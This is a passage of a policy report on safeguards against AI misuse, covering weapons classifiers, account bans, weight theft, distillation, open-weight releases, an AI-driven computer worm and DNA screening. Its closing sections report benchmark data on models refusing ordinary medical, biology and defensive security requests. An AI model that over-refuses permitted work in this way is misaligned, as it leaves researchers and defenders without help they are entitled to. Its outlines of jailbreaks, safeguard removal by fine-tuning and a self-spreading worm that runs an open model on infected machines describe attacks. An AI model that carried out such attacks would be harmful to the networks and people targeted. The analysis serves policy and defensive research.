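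After a year of tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the contents. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated test prompts so that NNSA could check the classifier's labels without seeing real users' conversations. Anthropic revised the classifier after NNSA's check. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 test prompts.

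The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic reports overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent, so the errors were 3.8 per cent of all prompts, and every one was a missed weapons prompt. Since the classifier missed 5.2 per cent of the weapons prompts, these must have made up about 73 per cent of the total (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). Only about 80 of the 300 prompts would then have been harmless. With no false alarms among 80 prompts, the true false alarm rate could still be nearly 4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

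Nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so even a low false alarm rate would matter. If 10 out of 100,000 such conversations were dangerous, a classifier with a 1 per cent false alarm rate would flag about 1,000 harmless ones along with nine or ten dangerous ones. When Anthropic tried the classifier on some of its real traffic, it wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know that it was running. Anthropic gives no detection rate for real traffic, which nobody could calculate without knowing what the classifier had missed.

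The arrangement is still a good model for a standard. NNSA could keep a secret set of test prompts and certify any company whose classifier passed, so companies would not need to learn why each prompt was dangerous. This would be harder in biology, because much of the dangerous knowledge is in published papers and legitimate researchers ask similar questions every day. The nuclear classifier mainly stops people at an early stage of planning, and tight control of nuclear materials remains the larger obstacle for a terrorist group.

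### Monitoring, bans and warnings

A provider can link suspicious requests to one another only if it keeps them. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data, but an organisation that already has an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without Anthropic retaining its data. Some users of the most dangerous capabilities may therefore be among the hardest to monitor. Anthropic is developing a system that would let eligible customers store the data on cloud servers they control. A standard could allow this arrangement if the provider could still search the records after an alert.

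Time to detection is the most useful measure of monitoring. An independent team could use ordinary accounts to run a mock attack on a practice network and record how many steps the team completed before the provider intervened. If Anthropic had stopped the French-speaking hacktivist after three break-ins, it would have prevented at least 11 others, even though its classifiers failed at first.

Bans work best when the provider knows who the person is. The operator in Anthropic's biology case returned within days, so a standard should require providers to report how many serious offenders return rather than how many accounts they close. The true number will be higher than the reported one, because providers will not recognise everyone who returns under another name.

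Other providers can act on a ban only if they hear about it. The Frontier Model Forum's members can already warn one another through a pilot, but several developers are not part of it. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), want AI companies to have seats in the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a planned hub for security warnings. They also want the government to plan for mandatory sharing, because they expect voluntary arrangements to weaken as companies have more to lose by being open. Since the Fable affair, Anthropic has promised to tell the government promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. This promise covers only Anthropic, and the government cannot fine the company simply for breaking it.

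A warning about a method of misuse can go to every provider with little risk to anyone, but one that names a person could lead them all to block an innocent user. A standard should therefore allow names only in serious cases that a human reviewer has checked, and give the person named a way to appeal.

### Stolen weights and rented computers

All these safeguards run on the provider's servers, so someone who steals the weights can avoid them. A standard could limit how many employees can access the weights, restrict what can leave the network that holds them, and require the developer to hire a team to test its security by trying to steal them. Anthropic already requires background checks, company-controlled devices and outbound network controls of customers who want to use its models for penetration testing. A regulator could reasonably require at least as much of the people who guard the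 weights.

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models and the physical systems that hold them. Developers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice must also state which attackers their security is meant to withstand, including non-state outsiders and insiders. California requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they secure unreleased model weights, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Many frameworks use phrases such as "as appropriate", which would make a violation hard to prove. The US federal guidance of October 2026 mentions protecting weights but is voluntary.

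Good security against thieves should stop most gangs, which can look for an easier target. It may not stop a state's intelligence service, and it won't help if an insider hands over a copy of the model. A regulator should test each developer against the kinds of attackers it claims to resist, because a single pass or fail wouldn't show which ones it can stop.

Cloud companies can check customers when they sell access to a model and when they rent out computers. Anthropic requires applicants to its cyber programme who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services to link their cloud account and prove that they administer it, so its checks still apply when another company handles the sale. A customer who rents computers to run a downloaded or stolen model does not go through an AI provider's checks. Only the cloud company knows who is paying, and it may not know which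 model the customer is running.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The rule was not final when the administration changed a year later, and it seems to have remained a proposal. Even a final version would have missed much of the problem. An American criminal could have ignored it because it covered only foreign customers. It also required reports only on training, and a gang may need only a few machines to run a model that someone else has trained. Identity checks on all customers would do more to help police trace an attacker. Auditors could test compliance by trying to rent computers under false names.

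### Requiring a control or a result

A standard can require a specific control, such as replacing API keys every seven days. An inspector can check this quickly, and a small company knows exactly what to do. But the company remains compliant even if thieves find a way to use a key within hours. A standard can instead require a result, so that the company chooses the method and complies only if it works. This approach is more useful for classifiers because developers keep changing how they build them.

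Stelling and colleagues recommend linking evidence of danger to evidence of safeguards in advance. When a measure of danger crosses one threshold, a measure of the safeguards must meet another, and a company that can't meet the second threshold should pause. For example, a hypothetical standard could require a hosted model whose cyber ability crosses a set threshold to block at least 99 per cent of dangerous requests. The provider would have to show this with 95 per cent confidence on a secret test that an independent body holds.

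A test that allows no failures needs 299 requests, because a model that blocked exactly 99 per cent of requests would pass only 5 per cent of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). If the rules allow one failure, the test needs 473. Even safeguards that blocked 99.5 per cent of requests would fail the 299-request test nearly four times in five, because they would let at least one request through. A larger test that allows a few failures would separate good safeguards from bad ones more fairly.

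The published figures are not enough to tell which companies would pass. Astra's 91.5 per cent and the nuclear classifier's 94.8 per cent are both below 99 per cent, but they come from different tests on different subjects, and Astra's test consisted of deliberate jailbreaks. Fable's classifier exceeded 99 per cent only on the technique that Amazon had reported. A common test would make these figures comparable. It would also need a limit on how many harmless requests a provider may block, because a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent.

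A pass mark for the average score should come with a separate rule for universal jailbreaks, so that one confirmed case triggers an urgent repair whatever the overall score. The testing body would also have to replace its test requests regularly, because providers will learn from the ones they fail and attackers will move on to others. For keys, identity checks and record keeping, where the weaknesses have known remedies, prescribing the control is cheaper and easier to enforce than setting a pass mark.

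## What can standards do once a capability can be copied or reproduced cheaply?

The safeguards on a hosted model do nothing to stop someone who has a private copy of it or another model nearly as good. Standards can delay this by making a capability harder to copy and by setting conditions on the release of open weights. Once attackers have such a model, governments have to address the other things they need, such as laboratory materials or unpatched networks.

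### Why capabilities get cheaper

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes AI policies that target the frontier from those that target a fixed capability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so a rule about the frontier applies to a few rich companies. But once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls steeply. A rule meant to keep a fixed capability, such as skill at finding software flaws, from criminals therefore has to cover more developers every year.

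Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* gives an early example of falling training costs. In 2017, training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, because both chips and training methods had improved. Capabilities therefore tend to spread even if the leading companies share nothing.

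The same trend undermines legal thresholds based on computing operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments could enforce international AI agreements, explains that such a threshold must keep falling to cover the same dangerous capabilities. Enforcement gets harder as the threshold falls, because smaller amounts of computing can be done in smaller buildings, on consumer graphics chips, or on machines spread over many sites. Finding hidden computing capacity is the task most likely to fail. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the American state laws will miss more capable models each year unless legislatures lower it.

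Some useful systems fall far below the threshold. Gupta and Reddie point out that the Ukrainian military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest hardware. They also note that Chinese companies trained DeepSeek-R1 and Hunyuan-Large on chips that complied with US export controls. An army and two large companies have resources that a gang lacks, but these cases show that a limit on computing can leave a good deal of capability unrestricted.

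### How much time can a control buy?

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, sets out a framework in which each group compares what a capability is worth to it with what it would cost to get. As the cost falls, more groups find it worthwhile, and demand rises further above the level of access that the government will tolerate. Controls can therefore weaken even if nobody changes them. They fail if closing the gap takes more enforcement than the government can sustain.

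Some invented numbers show how quickly this could happen. Suppose a capability costs $10 million at first and the cost falls tenfold each year. Ten groups would pay $10 million for it, 100 would pay $1 million, and the number of groups grows tenfold with each further tenfold drop in price. The authorities can monitor 200 groups and have a control that makes the capability five times as expensive to get.

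| | Cost without the control | Groups that would pay | Cost with the control | Groups that would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10 million | 10 | $50 million | 2 |
| After one year | $1 million | 100 | $5 million | 20 |
| After two years | $100,000 | 1,000 | $500,000 | 200 |
| After three years | $10,000 | 10,000 | $50,000 | 2,000 |

Without the control, the number of groups passes 200 after about 1.3 years. With it, that takes two years. The difference doesn't depend on how many groups there are. If a control multiplies the cost by *m*, and the cost falls by a factor of *k* each year, the delay in years is:

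log *m* / log *k* = log 5 / log 10 ≈ 0.7, or about eight months.

The delay is longer if costs fall more slowly. The image classifier became at least 200 times cheaper in four years, or about 3.8 times cheaper each year. At that rate, the same control would give a delay of nearly 15 months. Nobody has measured the rate for the capabilities that worry governments most, so these figures illustrate how the delay works and do not predict its length.

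Controls of this kind mostly affect groups for which the capability is barely worth having. In the example, if the control raises the price from $1 million to $5 million, a gang that would pay up to $2 million gives up after one year, while a group that would pay up to $20 million goes ahead.

More enforcement adds little time if its cost rises as fast as the number of groups. Doubling the authorities' capacity from 200 groups to 400 would add only another 0.3 years, or less than four months. Sytsma therefore recommends investing in methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of groups rises. One possibility is a check at a few suppliers of a scarce material, since the number of suppliers need not grow with the number of groups.

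In Sytsma's framework, a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them, so failure is not inevitable. But the framework also implies that export controls and rules on cloud access hold back a capability for a limited time and may never contain it permanently.

A control can even make things worse. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) describes a formal model of how users move between channels that society can monitor and channels it can't. In this model, making one channel harder to use may steer people as intended, have little effect, or speed up uncontrolled spread. For instance, suppose a provider demands identity documents from everyone who asks about network security, and a criminal switches to a downloaded model. The provider can no longer notice the attack, and the criminal has lost very little if the downloaded model is nearly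 as good. Regulators should therefore check how good the alternatives are before they tighten access to a hosted model.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between the best hosted models and the best open-weight ones shows roughly how long restricting access can work. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the lag is 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI has also estimated it at about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks, but based that on only two models.

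In late 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated that Chinese models were six to seven months behind American ones, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimated six and a half months. The second estimate is based on dozens of tests, on which China's best models scored about as well as American models had six and a half months earlier. This gap is a fair proxy for how far open-weight models lag, since most Chinese developers let anyone download their best models, but it would become a worse one if those developers started to withhold them.

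Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a lag of six and a half months would end in late October. The organisations in Project Glasswing may have had only that long to repair their software before others could download something similar. This is a rough indication rather than a forecast, because the lag is an average over many tests, and a Chinese model could match Mythos at mathematics while still trailing it at finding software flaws.

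### Copying through distillation

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, is an ordinary technique. OpenAI offers customers tools for it, and companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, covers developers who distill American models without permission and on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its control.

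According to CNAS, a stronger model can help train a weaker one by writing new training material, supplying examples of step-by-step reasoning, removing errors from existing data, and grading the weaker model's attempts at hard problems. None of this requires access to the stronger model's weights, so protecting the weights from theft does not prevent it.

Anthropic alleges that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that these contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. A third of that, 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, would be about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used in one stage of training its R1 model. CNAS overstates the difference when it says that even a third would exceed DeepSeek's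 figure by orders of magnitude. That is still a lot of text, but quantity alone does not show how much the models improved.

Properly measuring how much distillation improves a Chinese model would mean training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers. CNAS notes that outsiders lack the model and the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It infers that distillation works partly from the fact that competitive companies do it, which would be a remarkable mistake if it didn't help. This is reasonable but weak evidence, since a company may collect cheap data without knowing how much it helps.

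ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. The difference of about seven months covers everything they gain by following, including published research, methods that others have already proven, and stolen secrets. Stopping distillation alone would presumably set them back by less than that.

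These campaigns matter for non-state actors mainly in an indirect way. The companies that allegedly copied Claude are businesses, and nobody has shown that they wanted to help criminals. But if a company copies a model's programming skill and then releases its own weights, a gang can download some of that skill without contacting the American provider. The amount of dangerous capability that has spread this way is unknown.

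Providers can look for attempts to copy a model by distillation. CNAS lists four kinds of signal: the content of requests, the identity behind an account, the network it connects from, and its behaviour over time. But organisers spread requests over many accounts, and may also spread them over several companies. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service sends requests to Amazon, which promises not to share them with the model's developer. A standard could require the cloud company to look for distillation itself, so that it could keep that promise.

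*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers that illegally sell China access to the best American models. A rule against resale, like those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programmes, would have to reach these resellers to have much effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also working together through the Frontier Model Forum to counter unauthorised copying, according to Business Standard's *Development dilemma*.

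In April 2026, a White House memorandum on these campaigns previewed help for companies. The same week, a House committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives to copy. Withholding a model from the public gives those trying to copy it less to work with. ChinaTalk expects that if American companies held new models back for longer, the real gap would probably hold steady and might widen.

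### Conditions for releasing open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that there was no commonly adopted standard for when such a release was safe, so one company could publish the weights of a model that another considered too dangerous to release. They propose a tiered approach in which a developer must show more evidence of safety to release a more capable model.

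| Option | What it offers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | A last chance to withhold a dangerous model | Later tools or training may bring out a skill that the testers missed |
| Staged release, first as a hosted model and then to selected researchers | Time to see how people misuse the model | An early recipient may leak the weights, or a competitor may publish an equally capable model |
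| Removal of hazardous training data | A model with less dangerous knowledge to unlock | A user can supply the missing material, and useful knowledge may go too |
| No restriction | The full benefit of open access | Nobody can monitor or limit later use |

Tests should assume that users will remove the safeguards. Özcan and colleagues explain that someone with a model's weights can change its behaviour by training it on new data, with minimal cost and effort. Even well-meaning users can weaken safety training by accident, and standard evaluations often fail to reveal the damage. A developer's claim that its open-weight model refuses dangerous requests is therefore of little use to a regulator, who needs to know what the model can do after a capable team has tried to make it comply.

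Removing hazardous data before training is more promising in principle, since a model that never learned a fact cannot reveal it from memory. It suits biology better than computer security. A developer can try to leave out a narrow body of research on dangerous pathogens. But a model has to learn how programs fail in order to write good ones, and attackers use much of the same knowledge. A regulator would still want tests in which people try to restore what the developer removed, by training the model further or giving it documents to read.

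Licences add little protection. Some forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that developers in China used Meta's models for military purposes despite an explicit ban. Other developers do not restrict use. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI*, the Chinese company Z.ai published a model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter or sell it indefinitely as long as they keep the copyright notice.

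The case for openness is partly economic. Business Standard argues that cheap models could help Indian start-ups and public institutions in agriculture, education and healthcare. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run, but acknowledge that evidence on open-weight AI is limited. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* suggests that open models could also help the US military choose among suppliers and deploy AI securely. It also notes that the Biden administration's main report on the subject advised against restricting the wide availability of weights.

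Supporters of openness can also point out that a restriction often achieves very little if an equally capable model is already available. A sensible standard would therefore compare a new model with those that people can already download. But if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, every one may pass, and after ten releases the public may have a model that the regulator would have rejected at the start. So a standard needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison.

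The EU's Code of Practice acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release. It calls instead for the modest steps of adding safeguards before release, documenting the model clearly, and warning companies that build on it. These steps are useful, but they make protection depend almost entirely on a single decision by the developer. A foreign developer outside a country's jurisdiction may not have to take even these steps.

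### A worm that runs on its victims' computers

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another, built by researchers in Canada and Britain. Older worms relied on particular flaws, so repairing those flaws stopped them. This one used a freely available, open-weight language model to work out a different attack for each machine it targeted. It ran the model on computers it had already taken over, so it didn't need a model provider.

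The researchers ran the worm 15 times on a simulated company network of 33 machines, according to Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares* (2026). It spread across several types of system. The test does not show how the worm would fare against staff who noticed it and responded, or that any criminal has built one. David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*.

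Refusals, account bans and limits on the number of requests could not have stopped this worm because no AI company was handling its requests. Raising the price of computing would not have helped much either. The researchers point out that the victims' machines do the computing, so attacking one more target costs the attacker nothing, as iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* reports. Even a fivefold increase in computing prices would not change that. The attacker would need enough skill to build the first worm, but could then reuse it or pass it on.

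### Scarce materials

An attacker who wants a biological, chemical or radiological weapon still needs physical inputs. Sytsma expects these to remain scarce and governable after the models no longer are. Suppose the groups in the earlier invented example also need $500,000 of equipment, materials and laboratory work that AI does not make cheaper. The attack then always costs at least $500,000, even if the model is free, so fewer than 200 groups will ever think it worthwhile. A control that keeps those inputs expensive can last much longer than one that only delays access to the model.

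The 2025 laboratory trial supports this for novices, since few of those who had AI finished the core tasks even though the researchers supplied the materials. This protection will weaken if AI systems get better at teaching practical skills or if laboratories offer more automated services to customers they have not checked.

Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report that sets out nine strategies against AI-enabled biological attacks and calls the risk potentially catastrophic yet manageable. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers had done much more to evaluate the danger than to develop practical steps against it.

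One practical step is for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Screening works poorly if some suppliers do not take part, because a customer refused by one can try another. The 2024 US framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, so it did not cover privately funded buyers. A stronger rule would apply to every supplier and to sellers of machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

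Screening can also miss a dangerous order if the software does not recognise the sequence, and it may delay legitimate research. A regulator could test suppliers with harmless sequences designed to trigger an alert and publish the share that failed, withholding their names until they have had time to improve. Such a test directly measures how well screening works, which a rule that only requires companies to have a screening policy does not do.

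US rules on pathogens and EU rules on explosives precursors still apply when a buyer got advice from a downloaded model. They also still have known gaps, such as approved insiders and chemicals with everyday uses.

Radioactive materials deserve particular attention because only the radiological plans crossed the overall threshold in Amazon's 2026 test. The people who wrote those plans did not have to obtain any material, but a real attacker would. If AI does give more help with planning in this area, as the test suggests, secure storage and careful checks on buyers have become more valuable.

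UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already obliges every state to adopt and enforce effective laws against CBRN proliferation by non-state actors. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, want governments to affirm that this duty extends to risks from AI. But each state writes its own laws under the resolution, so a buyer may find weaker checks in another country.

The checks also need funding. Pan and Cheng treat the danger as a harm that developers impose on everyone else, like pollution, and propose a global tax based on how much each AI product could contribute to CBRN risks. The revenue would help fund the monitoring of weapons proliferation. Developers could lower their tax by adding safeguards, restricting access or building tools for inspectors.

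Taxing each model according to its share of the risk would rightly make developers pay for the risk they create, but nobody can yet measure that share. Companies cannot agree on a threshold for dangerous capability, so they would surely dispute a tax based on a finer scale. The tax would also be hard to collect on a model that its developer gives away, because it would have to be based on the release instead of on sales, and the developer might have little money in the country that imposed it. A flat levy on large AI companies would be cruder but easier to collect, and it could pay for DNA screening or secure storage without a precise estimate of each model's risk.

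### Why computer crime is harder to hold back

Computer crime has few comparable inputs for a government to control. The attacker's tools are software, which costs almost nothing to copy, and in the Toronto experiment even the computing power came from the victims. The targets are already connected to the internet. A failed attempt usually wastes a few minutes rather than ruining an experiment, so an attacker can learn by trying again.

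Extortionists need a way to collect the money, and Pan and Cheng note that machine learning already helps financial institutions detect illicit transfers. A government could require more checks on transfers. These checks would not stop an attacker who wanted to cause damage or publish people's political opinions, as the French-speaking hacktivist did.

Most of the work therefore falls to the owners of the systems that could be attacked. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* reports that the worm looked for publicly known but unpatched flaws, careless settings and other familiar weaknesses, which the researchers say most real attacks rely on. Repairing one flaw would not stop the worm, but repairing many would leave it fewer systems to infect.

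Defenders can stop a worm without repairing every vulnerable machine. Suppose each infected machine can reach ten others, and 30 per cent of those have a weakness the worm can use. Each infected machine then infects three others on average, and those three infect nine. If faster repairs cut the share of vulnerable machines to 8 per cent, each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average (10 × 0.08 = 0.8), and the outbreak dies out. Dividing the network so that each machine can reach only three others has a similar effect, even if 30 per cent are still vulnerable (3 × 0.3 = 0.9). The worm's creators recommend dividing networks this way and using AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Real networks are less uniform, and one well-connected machine can make this calculation wrong.

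CISA's deadlines for repairing software bind only federal civilian agencies. Legislators could extend the deadlines to operators of critical infrastructure and fund those that cannot afford the staff to meet them. They would also need an exception for equipment that an operator cannot safely switch off within two weeks, provided the operator isolates it in the meantime.

AI companies have started to help defenders. According to Mint's editorial *Futile to resist?*, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing and $4 million in cash to groups that secure open-source software. In late August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called on AI laboratories to give defenders more access to advanced tools, funding and training. The editorial raises the question of whether AI companies should also bear some liability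 if their agents find a flaw and someone exploits it before defenders can repair it. Liability would encourage the companies to warn owners quickly, but it could also discourage them from looking for flaws, so a law would do better to penalise late warnings than discovery.

### Using the delay

Toner concludes that it is a mistake to manage misuse mainly by trying to keep models from spreading, especially over more than a couple of years. She thinks a delay is still useful if defenders use it to prepare. Sytsma reaches much the same conclusion and would use the time for safeguards against the particular inputs that turn a capability into harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues likewise recommend that the United States extend its lead over China to gain time, and that it develop technologies that help society withstand disruption.

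Delay has value even if nobody repairs anything in the meantime. If restricted access prevents a serious attack for eight months, the people who would have died in those months benefit. For a severe biological threat, that could justify a good deal of inconvenience. But the benefit ends when the capability spreads, whereas a repaired power station or a well-run screening system continues to protect people afterwards.

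The larger difficulty is that some defences take longer to put in place than the delay lasts. CISA gave federal agencies two weeks to repair the Log4j flaw, so a lead of six or seven months could be enough for urgent software repairs if the owners have staff to make them. New laws take much longer. American rules on transfers of pathogens took effect about two years after the fraud of 1995, and the EU's first common limits on explosives precursors came nine years after the London bombings. If a government starts drafting a law on DNA screening only once a restricted model exists, it will probably still be drafting when others can download a similar model. It would do better to pass the law beforehand, so that when the new capability appears, officials only have to decide which powers to use and how urgently.

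## What do restrictions cost legitimate users, and how can that cost be cut?

Restrictions on AI fall mostly on people who mean no harm, because so few users are attackers. Suppose a hosted model has 10 million users, of whom 100 intend serious harm, and its classifier flags 95 per cent of the attackers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 95 attackers and about 10,000 other people (9,999,900 × 0.001). If the provider banned everyone flagged, it would ban about 105 innocent people for each attacker.

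Catching more attackers would hardly change this. Even if the classifier caught all 100, about 99 per cent of the people on the list would be innocent. Reducing false alarms would help much more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, the list would include about 1,000 innocent people, and attackers would make up nearly 9 per cent of it.

A second check can also shorten the list of people the classifier flags. Suppose trained staff read the recent conversations of everyone on the list, confirm 90 per cent of the attackers and clear 98 per cent of the others.

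| | Classifier alone | Classifier, then staff |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers stopped | 95 | About 86 |
| Innocent people blocked | About 10,000 | About 200 |
| Attackers as a share of those blocked | 0.9% | 30% |
| People whose conversations staff read | None | About 10,100 |

The staff clear 9,800 innocent people, but also nine or ten attackers. At half an hour per person, the reviews take about 5,000 hours, or roughly a year for three reviewers. If the classifier flagged this many people every week, the provider would need about 150 reviewers. They would also read the private conversations of 10,000 innocent people, some containing, perhaps, unpublished research or patients' details. An automated second check would be cheaper and less intrusive, but it would repeat the classifier's mistakes if both reacted to the same words.

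Even a careful reviewer may not be able to tell who is dangerous. When Anthropic banned several biologists in 2026, it could not determine whether their intentions were benign, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. It banned them because they did sensitive research and tried to hide what they were doing.

A false alarm rate is also hard to interpret unless it specifies whether it counts users or requests. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of requests rather than users, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), assuming the errors are independent. In practice, false alarms cluster among people whose work resembles misuse. If all 10,000 false alarms fell on a group of 50,000 biologists, the classifier would flag one in five of them.

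### Biology and medicine

Safeguards that rarely trigger overall can still trigger often in a particular field. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, says that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure includes justified triggers as well as false alarms. It could also be that low even if the safeguards blocked every biologist, provided biology made up less than 5 per cent of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

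*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals on ordinary medical questions. The table covers five of its eight tests.

| Test | Subject | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US medical licensing exams | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA | Findings of biomedical papers | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedXpertQA, text version | Specialist medical exams | 2,450 | 12.4% |
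| PathVQA | Images of tissue samples | 171 | 41.5% |
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,122 | 99.4% |

Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4 per cent of the questions on the text tests, so the material was not obviously dangerous. On MedQA, Fable 5 did not answer 258 questions correctly, usually because it refused, and all three other models got 215 of those right. The researchers asked each question only once, so the exact rates are uncertain, but chance cannot explain differences this large.

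Their account of which rare diseases cause refusals is less reliable. They report that Fable 5 refused nearly all cases of inborn metabolic disease but answered about half the cases in a group that included many adult autoimmune diseases. This pattern probably describes a second run, in which the model was given plainer wording and answered 104 of the 1,115 questions it had first refused. The figures for all the groups also imply 104 answers, whereas the model refused all but seven questions under the original prompt.

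Anthropic had expected many false alarms. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and it wanted to release the model to users in other fields. These measurements describe the model as first released, before Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards in August 2026. But Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research in November.

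Other tests suggest that the burden on biologists depends on what they ask for. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on requests for help with protein design. Each task came in three versions that differed mainly in the target, which ranged from a harmless human protein to a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. Across the models, refusal rates for the harmless version ranged from zero to 91.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9 per cent of these requests and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 per cent. Both refused every request in the riskiest group, so the newer model's extra caution did not increase refusals there. Grok 4.20 distinguished more between the two groups, refusing 3.0 per cent of the harmless requests and 81.7 per cent of the riskiest.

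The researchers work for a company that had run into such refusals, so they had a reason to look for the problem. Even their riskiest requests had a plausible research purpose, and a model that refuses all of them may be too strict. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found fewer wrongful refusals. Most of the 52 models tested answered more than 98 per cent of harmless questions, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 76.3 per cent. These questions were generally shorter and more conceptual than requests to design a protein, so a model that rarely refuses a student reading about viruses may still be almost useless to a protein engineer.

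Refusals do more damage when an AI agent carries out a long task, because one refusal can stop the whole job. If each of ten steps has an independent 4 per cent chance of refusal, about a third of jobs will fail (1 − 0.96¹⁰). *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hidden hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the hazardous ones.

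The result is good evidence that filters react to vocabulary, but it does not mean they are worse than useless. The researchers wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid alarming words and hid the danger in attached data, whereas many of the routine tasks mentioned pathogens or toxins. The result therefore does not show how the filters would treat a careless attacker who asks openly.

### Security work

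*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 exchanges with AI models from an American competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 per cent of them, counting evasive answers as refusals. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests for help strengthening systems against attack and 34.3 per cent of requests for help analysing malicious software, but none of the requests for help reading activity logs.

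Students who said they had permission were refused more often, 21.8 per cent of the time against 11.6 per cent for the others. This may be because they mainly said so when asking for something sensitive. But when the researchers removed the claims of permission, the rate fell to 13.7 per cent. Part of that fall may be luck, because the researchers describe rewording requests that had already failed, and a model sometimes answers on a second try. It is reasonable for a model to ignore a typed claim of permission, since an attacker can type the same words, but treating the claim as evidence of guilt punishes honest users. A provider that has verified an account can supply proof of permission.

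The three models date from 2024, so these rates should not guide a standard for current models. In August 2026, refusals led OpenAI to offer vetted defenders a less restricted model, which suggests that the problem persisted but does not show how common it was.

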